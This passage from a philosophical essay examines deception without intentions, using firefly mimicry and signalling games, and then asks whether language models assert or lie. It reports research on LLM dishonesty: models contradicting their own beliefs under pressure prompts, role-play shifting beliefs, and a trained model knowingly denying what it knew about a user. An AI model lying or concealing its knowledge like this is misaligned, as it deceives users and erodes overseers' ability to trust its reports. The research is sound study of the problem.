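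A model's indirect connection with the world is not a decisive objection, since most of us also know of enriched uranium only from other people, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. The objection about beliefs is more serious. Suppose the raters think that a politician lied, but she told the truth. A model that agrees with them gets a high rating. If this happens often enough, training will preserve a state that tracks what raters believe to be lies, and that state will perform its function perfectly when it classifies the politician's true statement as a lie.

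What a state was selected for depends on the cases included in training. The state in the tenant's machine became active whenever a statement conflicted with a record. Suppose its training had included many honest mistakes, and well-informed raters had marked down every answer that called one a lie. A state that responded to any conflict would then have led to poor ratings, and training would have favoured one that also depended on what the speaker believed. If such a state still responded to the landlord's honest email, it would have misrepresented him. But if every conflict with the records in training was also a lie, selection did not distinguish between the two. The machine would be in much the same position as the frog, and we would have no good reason to say it was wrong.

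It is also unclear whose function this is. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true ones. That would make the model a more elaborate version of the vending machine, with a meaning that depends on who owns the company. Dretske would probably have been more generous. When Dennett put the survival robot to him, he answered that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was created, but could acquire it by learning. Training with human ratings resembles both cases. The raters choose what to reward, like the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama, but they do not choose the internal states that earn the reward, and usually have no idea what those states are. An animal trainer is in a similar position, yet people attribute a dog's belief about where its food is to the dog, not to the trainer.

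Other recent work looks for meaning in what a model is like now. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers whether a model's states could represent things because the states are related to one another as the things are. For example, in 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark estimated the latitude and longitude of cities from a language model's internal states, which suggests that the states form something like a map. As with Harnad's image of a horse, resemblance alone is not enough, so the model must also use the correspondence to produce its answers. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes a theory that doesn't use functions that depend on a system's history. This would avoid an odd consequence of the historical view. If a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the numbers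 in the tenant's machine, the two machines would answer every question identically, but only the trained one could be wrong about her landlord. A theory without history would need another way to explain what makes one output a mistake, which is what Kripke's sceptic asked about the adding machine.

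## Fooling and being fooled without intentions

A frog that strikes at a drifting seed may be wrong about the seed, but the seed has not fooled it. Fooling usually involves a second party who gains from the mistake. On the traditional definition, you deceive someone only if you intentionally cause her to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis consider this too narrow in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. If the definition does cover all deception, a system without beliefs or intentions can neither fool anything nor be fooled. But biologists have long described insects as deceiving one another, and philosophers have tried to define this kind of deception in a model that includes only signals, actions and payoffs.

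### Signals without speakers

The model comes from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. A sender observes the state of the world but can do nothing about it except send a signal. A receiver can act but sees only the signal. The state and the receiver's act together determine what each of them gets. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) gives an example of such a signalling game. A husband phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet, and he brings an umbrella if she says it is. Both are better off if his choice suits the weather.

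With two states, two signals and two acts, the sender has four possible rules for turning states into signals, and the receiver has four for turning signals into acts. Only two of the sixteen combinations produce the right act every time, and they differ only in which signal goes with which state. Once the players have settled on one of these, neither can do better by changing only its own rule. The signals are conventional because either could have been paired with rain. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account of convention as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

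Lewis assumed rational players, so his model began with creatures that already have thoughts. In 1996, the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection could replace the players' reasoning (Godfrey-Smith, 2012, *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*). Rules that bring higher payoffs become more common, and this can be enough to bring a population to one of the two successful combinations. In this version, a payoff is just whatever makes a rule spread. Skyrms wanted a theory that would cover even bacteria, which also send and receive signals.

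He therefore needed a way to describe what a signal conveys without asking what anyone means by it. In *Signals* (2010), he compares the probability of each state given the signal with its probability overall:

log₂ [ P(state given signal) / P(state) ]

The content of the signal is the list of these numbers, one for each state. A number is positive if the signal makes that state more probable, zero if it leaves its probability unchanged, and minus infinity if it rules the state out. The probabilities follow from how often each state occurs and what senders do when it does, so they need not be anyone's opinions.

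### The false flash

A male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flashes as he flies at night, and a receptive female of his species answers from a perch. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, sometimes answer too, and eat him if they can catch him. Lloyd (1984) reported in *Occurrence of Aggressive Mimicry in Fireflies* that naturalists had observed this trick in ten species of *Photuris*, one of which hunts at least eleven kinds of prey. Lloyd (2018) later called it "unconscious biological mimicry", though he wondered whether a few cases went further.

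Some invented numbers show how Skyrms's measure works. On a given night, a mate is near with probability 0.27, a predator with probability 0.03, and nobody with probability 0.70. Mates and predators always flash, so the chance of a flash is 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30. After a flash, the chance that a mate is near is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9.

| State | Probability before the flash | Probability after it | Skyrms's measure |
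|---|---|---|---|
| Mate near | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.74 |
| Predator near | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| Nobody near | 0.70 | 0 | minus infinity |

Suppose a mate is worth 5 to the male and a predator minus 20. If predators send a tenth of the flashes, approaching one is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 on average. A male who ignores it gets nothing, because he has nowhere else in particular to go, so he does better to approach. If predators send a share *q* of the flashes, approaching is worth 5 − 25*q*, which falls to zero when *q* is one fifth. Above that, males who ignore flashes do better and selection should favour them, so the predators' trick works only while most flashes are honest.

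Real males seem to be quite good at escaping. Maquitico and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, watched *Photuris* females hunting in a Mexican forest, and only 9 of their 92 observations ended in capture. The males often hovered within a metre of the predator for several minutes, exchanging signals without coming closer, but flew more directly to females of their own species. When a predator moved towards them, they often dropped several centimetres out of reach. In an earlier study of another *Photuris* species, Lloyd found capture rates between 4% and 54%, depending on the prey.

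These studies do not show what share of the flashes a male meets comes from predators, so they cannot confirm or refute the figure of one in ten. They do suggest that approaching a predator is often not fatal. If being eaten counted as a loss of 20 but only one approach in ten to a predator ended that way, the average loss would be 2. Males would then gain on average by approaching as long as predators sent fewer than five sevenths of the flashes, so most flashes could be false without giving males a reason to ignore them.

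### Misled, or only kept in the dark?

Skyrms says that a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other. He calls it deception if senders send the misinformation systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. Neither definition requires anyone to intend or believe anything. The predator's flash qualifies as deception because it raises the probability of a mate from 0.27 to 0.9 when there is no mate, and the predator may get a meal.

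However, the false flash also raises the probability of the true state, that a predator is present, from 0.03 to 0.1. If the male could work out the odds, he would have a better idea of his danger after the flash than before it. The honest flash raises the chance of a predator when there is really a mate, so it carries misinformation too, by Skyrms's definition. Skyrms can still deny that the honest flash is deceptive, since it does the male no harm. But then the harm distinguishes the false flash from the honest one, since the misinformation is the same in both.

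Skyrms's definition of deception also covers signals that leave something out. In one of his games, which Fallis and Lewis turn into a story about an imaginary species, a third of the females live on land, a third in water and a third in both. A male has to choose where to mate. If he knew that a female lived only on land, or that she lived in both places, he would choose the spot that gives him 10 and her 2. If he knows only that she isn't purely aquatic, his best choice is the beach, which gives him 8 and her 10. These two kinds of female therefore benefit from sending the same signal, while aquatic females send another. Skyrms counts the shared signal as deception because it raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2, benefits the female and harms the male. He used a version of this game to argue, against Immanuel Kant, that universal deception is possible.

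Fallis and Lewis reply with a street performer's trick. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over an empty one. The chance that the ball is under any given one of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2, exactly as in the game, but you have learned something and nobody has misled you. Godfrey-Smith makes the same criticism when he writes that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

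Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's general idea but change the details. On their view, a signal is misleading only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. The sender must also benefit in a way that explains why it sends the signal, so the misleading effect is not an accident. The receiver does not have to suffer, since people sometimes tell white lies to spare someone embarrassment.

Fallis and Lewis give an example from the same game. Suppose land females send signal A seven times in nine and signal B otherwise, while females that live in both places send B seven times in nine and A otherwise. When a female that lives in both places sends A, the probability that she lives in both falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the male takes her for a land female with probability 7/9. He goes to the beach after either signal, she gets her highest payoff, and nobody can do better by changing strategy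 alone. Fallis and Lewis call this deception.

They then accept the surprising conclusion that, among real fireflies, the predator is being sneaky but is not deceiving the male. When the mimicry was new, a flash made it much more likely that a mate was there and less likely that a predator was, so a predator's flash was misleading. Once the mimicry is established, a flash only rules out the possibility that nobody is there, just as turning over the empty cup rules out one place for the ball.

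This verdict depends on how we measure accuracy. The logarithmic measure depends only on the probability of the true state, which rises from 0.03 to 0.1, so by that measure the male is better informed. Another common measure, the Brier rule, adds up the squared errors over all the states. Here the total rises from 1.50 to 1.62, so by the Brier rule he is worse informed. Fallis and Lewis write that their argument does not depend on which measure is right. That is true for their own games, where all the states start out equally likely, but not for these fireflies. In a 2016 paper they had argued that results of this kind show a fault in the Brier rule.

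Even on the logarithmic measure, the line between deceptive and non-deceptive flashes falls in an odd place. Suppose the mimicry is spreading and only some predators flash. Until about 28% of them do, a flash lowers the probability that the sender is a predator, so a predator's flash is misleading. Above 28%, a flash raises that probability, and by this measure the deception is over. But the male responds in the same way above and below 28%, and the predator eats him in both cases.

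A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay about this problem, describes a case like this. A walker's dog is equally likely to be north, south, east or west of him. Two thirds of the local people want to help him, and the rest point in exactly the wrong direction. The dog is to the north, and a hostile local points south. If the walker knows the proportions, the chance of north has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, but the chance of south has risen to 2/3, so he walks away from his dog. It would be strange to deny that the local deceived him, since the signal made the wrong act look best, as the predator's flash also does.

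Fallis and Lewis seem to have come round to a similar view. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver.

### What the flash is for

We can call the predator's flash false only if its content is narrower than "a mate or a predator is near". Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) propose a narrower content in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. They accept that a signal has informational content, which they identify with the probabilities of the states after the signal, here 0.9, 0.1 and 0. They argue that it also has functional content, which consists of the states that explain why senders and receivers keep using the signal as they do.

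They calculate it by comparing payoffs:

- Find what each party would get on average if the receiver had to act without any signal. In the example this baseline is zero.
- For each state in which senders use the signal, check whether the receiver's response leaves both parties above their baselines. If it doesn't, the state counts for nothing.
- Weight each remaining state by its probability after the signal and by the smaller of the two parties' gains, and scale the weights so that they add up to one.

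A mate's flash benefits both fireflies, while a predator's flash benefits only her. All the weight therefore goes to the state in which a mate is near, and that is what the flash means. A predator's flash is false, and she deceives the male if it leads him to act in a way that benefits her and harms him. If he hovers for a while and leaves, she has only attempted to deceive him.

Skyrms and Barrett apply this method to the fireflies and get the content "I am Photinus, ready to mate". Their own method, which takes a signal's content from the situations where sender and receiver have a common interest, gives the same result. The word "wolf" would still mean wolf if boys who cried wolf were more common, because it does not get its meaning from them. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys also sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, and grab the bananas if a higher-ranking monkey flees. The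 calls mean danger because on other occasions fleeing is good for the monkey that flees.

This account and the one Fallis and Lewis gave in 2019 disagree about both fireflies and the game with signals A and B. In the game, the method of Shea and colleagues gives both signals the content "not purely aquatic", because both parties gain from the beach whichever kind of female sends them. That content is true, so nobody is deceiving anyone. Shea and colleagues' verdict seems better in both cases, since the male in the game gets 8 out of a possible 10 at the beach with either kind of female, while a male firefly that approaches a predator may be killed.

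The functional account still depends on how the theorist divides the world into states. If the model had a single state, "a female firefly is near", approaching would be worth 2.5 in that state, the flash would mean that a female was near, and every predator's flash would be true. Shea and colleagues discuss a related problem and leave it open. Here there is good reason to keep the states apart, because it matters greatly to the male which female he finds. Their definition of deception also requires harm to the receiver, so it excludes white lies, and their account gives no content to some stable signals that leave both parties worse off than silence would. They describe functional contents as simpler relatives, or perhaps precursors, of meaning in language and thought.

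Within those limits, the verb "to fool" does not require a mind. A predator could fool a firefly even if the firefly were an automaton in every respect. If a seller slips a stone into a light packet and the shop scale issues a blank label, the seller has used the scale to fool the shopkeeper. The scale itself has not been fooled, because a wrong label does not harm it and no payoff shaped its response.

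### Being fooled and being a fool

A male firefly that flies to a predator isn't necessarily being foolish. If a tenth of flashes come from predators, approaching every flash is the best rule he can follow, because a male that avoided the trick by never approaching would never mate. People can also be fools without anyone fooling them, like a man who bets his rent on a horse because he likes its name.

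Wiener's comparison of the fool to a rat in a maze suggests a mechanical definition. A person is a fool in a given kind of situation to the extent that an observer who knows the situation can predict what he will do. This definition doesn't refer to beliefs or interests, and the knaves' opinion samples could measure how closely people fit it.

Suppose a man who claims to be from the bank phones Ann and Beth every month and asks for their card numbers. Ann always reads hers out. Beth always hangs up and calls the bank on the number printed on her card. After a few months, the caller can predict both of them with certainty, so by this definition they are equally foolish. A third customer, who tosses a coin to decide whether to read out her number, would be less foolish than Beth. The rat example doesn't support the definition either, because a rat that has learned where the food is runs straight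 to it, and is easier to predict than one that is still searching.

It seems too broad to define a fool as someone whose predictability other people can profit from. That definition would not count Beth as a fool, since the caller gets nothing from her. But it would count the male firefly, because predators profit from his predictability, even though his rule is still his best one. It would also count a doctor who always stops to help, if a thief who knew this staged an accident. She would be his victim, but few people would call her a fool for stopping.

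In *Cybernetics*, Wiener also says that the fool neglects his own ultimate interest, and Beth does not neglect hers. We could try to measure this neglect by comparing the rule a person follows with the best rule available to him, given the evidence he has:

loss = average payoff of the best available rule − average payoff of his own rule

Beth's loss is zero or close to it, and Ann's is large. The male firefly's loss is zero when predators send a tenth of the flashes. If their share rose to three tenths, approaching would be worth minus 2.5 and ignoring flashes zero, so a male that still approached would have a loss of 2.5. This definition is much better, and an automaton could still meet it.

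However, it takes the payoffs for granted. For fireflies, we can measure payoffs by counting offspring. If we did the same for people, a nun would count as a fool because she has no children. If we inferred people's payoffs from their choices instead, Ann must have preferred to read out her number, and nobody could be a fool. Wiener presumably used a man's "ultimate interest" to mean what is really good for him, which he can be wrong about and fail to choose.

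The definition also ignores what we can reasonably expect of someone. Clara, who has advanced dementia, reads out her card number every month, as Ann does, and loses just as much. But calling Clara a fool would be cruel and inaccurate. Ann had heard the bank's warnings and could have followed them, but she didn't bother. When we call Ann a fool, we judge that she took less care than a person with her abilities should.

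A mechanist can explain part of this difference. A clear warning would change what Ann does if she attended to it, but not what Clara does. An automaton could be sensitive to warnings in this way, and an engineer could test whether it was. But such a test would not show how much care is enough. A man who phones the bank three times before every purchase is also a fool, because he wastes his time guarding against a small risk. We could subtract the lost time from his payoffs, but we would first have to decide how much an afternoon is worth compared with the money he might lose.

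The male that keeps approaching when 30% of the flashes are false does badly by the only standard that applies to him, and warier males may eventually replace him. But "fool" is the wrong word for him, because he had no warning that he could have understood and ignored.

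## Lying: assertion and belief

Lying depends on what someone says and believes, not only on its effect on others. When a *Photuris* female answers a male's flash, she may fool him, but she does not lie to him, because she makes no statement and we have no reason to think she has a belief about which species she belongs to that the flash contradicts.

### Definitions of lying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, which has four conditions:

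- The liar makes a statement, in words or other conventional signs.
- She believes that the statement is false.
- She makes it to another person.
- She intends that person to believe that it is true.

On this definition, a lie can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner called Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the soldiers catch him in the cemetery.

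A statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it, however misleading it is. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has tried to deceive John without lying to him.

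The condition about intention is the most disputed. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines a witness who has to give false testimony to save his own life but doesn't need anyone to believe it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception*, Carson thinks that such a witness lies even if he doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Carson defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false or probably false, made in a context where she "warrants" its truth, meaning she promises or guarantees it, at least implicitly. An actor on stage gives no such guarantee. Because Carson's definition requires the statement to be false, it does not count Ibbieta as a liar.

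Bald-faced lies, which the speaker makes no attempt to disguise, also challenge the traditional definition. Carson's best-known example is a student who tells the dean that he didn't cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he did, but the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. Krstić (2021) lists many philosophers, from Aquinas to Carson and Roy Sorensen, who hold that you lie whenever you assert something you believe is false. Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that the student is only saying the words as a formality and isn't really telling the dean anything.

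Jennifer Saul, in her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, also leaves the intention to deceive out of her definition of lying. She thinks people lie if they say something they believe to be false and take themselves to be guaranteeing its truth, setting aside metaphor, irony and slips of the tongue. Someone who only misleads, like Mary, says something true and leaves the hearer to draw a false conclusion. Saul doubts that this is usually any better morally. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, happy and healthy, but knows that a truck has since killed him. It would be odd to think much better of the doctor for saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" than for saying "He's fine".

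All these definitions require a state that counts as a belief, an act that counts as a statement or assertion, and a mismatch between the two. The shop scale has no state we would call a belief about honesty, so it cannot lie even when its label is wrong.

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that lying is a language-game that has to be learned like any other. He uses "language-game" for an activity in which words have a use, such as giving orders or reporting what happened. Just before this, he asks whether we are too hasty in assuming that a baby's smile is not a pretence. The baby is neither pretending nor being sincere, because it has not yet learned any practice in which a smile could be false. Similarly, a child can lie about a broken cup only after she has learned that people rely on what she tells them. If this is right, an engineer could not make a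 liar just by wiring a machine to print falsehoods. But the remark leaves open whether a machine could learn to take part in the practice of telling people things.

### Vouching for a statement

In 1942 G. E. Moore noticed that no one can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although the two halves can both be true. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it, and then denies believing it. A pupil who reads the first half aloud from a worksheet doesn't represent herself as believing it, so she can add that she doesn't.

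Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise this difference. They gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asked whether they made sense when a speaker called Robin said them. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points if the models reasoned in writing first, and by 40 if they did not. The worksheet made much less difference to ordinary sentences. However, some models mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning about such sentences, so they may have been recalling Moore's paradox instead of reasoning about Robin's situation.

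The models did worse on a second test. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say Moore's sentence in each. They also gave the models the sentence and asked which situation Robin was probably in. A listener who interprets Robin by thinking about what a speaker would say should give matching answers to the two questions, but many models did not. For example, most of the models answered that Robin would not say the sentence if she had good evidence for something but could not bring herself to believe it. When given the sentence, however, they answered that she might well be in that situation. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned in writing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

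This is some evidence that the models recall a rule about assertion without using it to understand a speaker. But the models were compared with an ideal listener, and people might not meet that standard either. The models were also judging what Robin could say, which is different from vouching for something themselves. The results therefore give only limited support to arguments such as Tiehen's, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, that language models cannot understand causes, so cannot understand minds, and so cannot assert anything.

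### Can something assert if nobody can hold it to account?

If a friend tells the tenant that an engineer has checked her boiler and this turns out to be false, she can complain to him, ask him for an explanation and trust him less in future. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) think the possibility of such sanctions is part of what makes his remark an assertion. They require that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with can sanction it. They think a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable a model to meet it, but the model still fails the second.

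A dictator can make assertions even if nobody dares to contradict him, but blame could at least work on him if anyone were in a position to blame him. A better objection is that training penalises a language model for false answers. However, the company's raters do this, usually before the tenant uses the model, and it isn't clear that their corrections are sanctions. A shopkeeper who adjusts a faulty scale is not holding it to account. Jonas's question about whether anything matters to a machine applies here again, since it is hard to see how we could sanction something that has nothing to lose.

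Perhaps, then, the company that makes or uses the machine is making the assertion. People already speak through intermediaries. A press officer can make a statement on a minister's behalf, and we can lie to a bank by typing false answers into its cash machine. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to produce such proxy assertions. The law sometimes takes a similar view. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on a false statement about refunds from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot, as for the rest of its website.

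This is a sensible way to decide who should pay, but it doesn't always identify a speaker. A minister usually knows roughly what her press officer will say, whereas nobody at an airline has read most of its chatbot's replies, let alone believed or disbelieved them. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in responsibility. When someone tells us something, that particular person is answerable to us for it, and Löhr thinks the best candidate for that role is the chatbot. We must then either conclude that chatbots don't really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

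Mallory (2023) would avoid the problem by treating conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. We pretend it is telling us things, but we can still learn from it, as we do from a measuring instrument. On this view, a chatbot's false statement is like a wrong reading on a gas meter. That seems right for some uses, but the tenant isn't pretending when she relies on the answer, and a gas meter can't answer her follow-up questions.

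Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne find neither the proxy view nor the fiction view satisfactory. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), they find serious reasons both to accept and to deny that chatbots assert, and they propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how children learn. A toddler who says "Daddy gone" is doing something very like asserting before she understands what it is to answer for her words, and adults treat her as a speaker while she learns. This fits Wittgenstein's remark well. But toddlers grow into people who can answer for what they say, partly because their parents hold them to it, and nobody has shown that today's chatbots are on a similar path. The comparison gives us a reason to allow for cases between asserting and not asserting, but it doesn't tell us how close a proto-assertion could come to lying.

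### Indifference to the truth

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for lies because another word fits better. Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he says that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, while the bullshitter misrepresents "his enterprise", or what he is up to. One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history, and he doesn't much care whether what he says is true.

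Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the concept of bullshit to language models, which they describe as indifferent to the truth of what they produce. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what one is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They think language models clearly produce at least the soft kind. Calling the output bullshit avoids the awkward assumptions that the model believes something else, as "lying" suggests, or that it is normally trying to perceive the world, as "hallucinating" suggests.

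Wiener had nearly the same idea when he wrote of statements irrelevant to the truth. The advertisers and politicians he had in mind are bullshitters in Frankfurt's full sense because they hide their aim from their audience. The soft sense is much easier to satisfy. A machine that shuffled words at random would have no concern for truth, but nobody would call it a bullshitter unless someone presented its sentences as information.

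The description was also more plausible for systems trained only to produce likely text than for systems trained to give correct answers. Experiments can now partly settle whether a model is indifferent to the truth. Liars have to keep track of the truth to avoid it, whereas the truth makes no difference to what a bullshitter says. So when a model produces a falsehood, we can try to find out whether it would have given the right answer in other circumstances, and whether anything inside it represented that answer.

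### Separating falsehood from ignorance

If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may simply have the wrong information. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to distinguish such errors from lies by asking about the same fact in different circumstances. One proposition was that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each proposition they wrote a "pressure prompt", which describes a realistic situation where telling the truth would conflict with another aim. They also asked about the proposition neutrally three times and, if it had a yes-or-no answer, added two related questions. If the neutral answers agreed, they treated that answer as the model's belief. They counted the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted that belief.

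They tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted its neutral answer in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but did not lie less often. One of the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, lied in only 13.1% of cases but was plainly honest in only 13.9%. In the rest it was evasive, refused to answer or had no consistent belief to contradict. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the prompts were designed to elicit lies, so the figures do not measure how often people now meet such falsehoods in ordinary use.

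The design distinguishes lying from ignorance well, because a misinformed model would give the same wrong answer in both situations. It does less to establish an intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues say they built this intention into the examples and did not test for it separately. They did ask GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with their own verdicts in 83.6% of cases. But asking a model later may show what it favours now, not what it believed when it gave the earlier answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about a guessing-game experiment, and it also applies here.

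Consistent answers also may not amount to belief. A person who believes it will rain not only says so but also takes an umbrella and turns down a bet on sunshine. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a similar connection between models' outputs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and responses to bets. They then tried to predict some of these outputs from the others using a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

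For example, if a bet gains *r* points when an event happens and loses one point when it doesn't, someone who wants to maximise her expected points should accept it when:

*z* × *r* > 1 − *z*, that is, when *z* > 1 / (*r* + 1)

At *r* = 2, she should accept if she thinks the event has more than a one-in-three chance of happening. Smolin and Wilder also described the same choice to the models in other ways, such as by saying that missing a case of kidney disease was twice as bad as a false alarm. They allowed only simple relationships in which a higher *z* made a "yes" more likely, because a complicated enough rule could make a single number fit any behaviour.

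For the most capable models, predictions based on one number correctly ordered pairs of cases where a model's outputs differed roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the relationships in two areas and tested them in the third. Weaker models were much less consistent, and their answers often changed when the same choice appeared as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs. The shop scale also has an internal number that predicts every label it prints. But that number has only one use, while the models' outputs are consistent across tasks and in forms that were not used to fit the predictions. If beliefs are whatever best explains a system's choices, as some philosophers hold, this consistency is good evidence that the models have beliefs. Searle would say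 it shows only that they behave as if they did.

### Which character believes it?

Language models can speak as almost anyone, so it can be unclear whose beliefs their statements express, a problem that rarely arises with people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs are less stable than those of humans or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that says something false under pressure might therefore be speaking for a character who believes it.

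To find out whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as people from the past. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce inside the model. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure?" and a remark that many experts disagreed, and tested whether it would reason from the claim. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

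| Training | Shift in the probe's score for false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Fuller training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Narrow training in harmful behaviour | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is for a different effect, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes its behaviour worse in general. The false claims in that row are also different, and the shift of 0.28 is for claims about historical atrocities.

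After training on examples alone, the model adopted the character almost perfectly but usually abandoned the character's mistakes when challenged, often while still speaking in character. It stood by true claims from the same period 64.9% of the time. This looks more like playing a role than a change in belief. The other kinds of training seem to change beliefs more deeply, so we cannot assume that a model always "really" believes what it would have said before training. Sturgeon and colleagues also admit that the probe may detect how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model treats it as true. Its scores helped to predict which claims the model would defend, but only weakly.

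*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) decides by convention whose belief counts. It takes a model's "default belief" to be what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and it calls any answer that contradicts this a lie. This is convenient for testing detectors but too broad as a definition. An actor who plays Iago contradicts his own beliefs without lying to the audience, because he has not guaranteed that what he says is true. For the same reason, a model that praises the aether when a user asks it to play Darwin has not lied to her.

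### Looking inside the model

In other experiments, researchers intervene in the process that produces a falsehood. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They chose questions that it nearly always answered correctly when asked plainly and nearly always answered wrongly when told to lie. They then switched off the 12 most important of its 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The model was still instructed to lie, but it gave false answers about as often as it did by ordinary error. In another test, adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and the opposite adjustment reduced it to zero.

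These results count against describing every false output as bullshit. The model had the right answer available, and a particular part of its mechanism made it produce something else. Someone who didn't care what the capital of Australia was would have no reason to avoid saying Canberra. However, the model was following an order to say something false, which is closer to reading a line than to deceiving anyone, and the 12 heads may just carry out that order. Huan and colleagues partly address this with a simulated salesperson that had a motive to hide a product's faults but no direct instruction to lie. The same kind of adjustment made it more honest but usually reduced its sales somewhat.

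Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say something false might have come to believe it, or might produce it as a reflex. They therefore trained 13 models, each to have a hidden belief that it used in other tasks. One was trained to believe that its user was female. Asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it chose the feminine *contente* and, in its written reasoning, explained the choice by the user's sex. When the user asked whether it thought she was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny it, then answered that it had no information about her gender.

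This has more of the structure of a lie than a bare contradiction does, because the model relied on the same information elsewhere and its reasoning connected that information with the denial. But Cooney and colleagues had trained the model to reason and answer this way, so a sceptic can say that they taught it to write out a liar's thoughts. Cooney and colleagues also identify a circularity in testing lie detectors. The test requires cases where we already know what the model believes, but finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. Detectors that had done well on models told to lie did much worse on Cooney and colleagues' models, so the internal signals they pick up may not be signs of lying in general.

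### One answer, several verdicts

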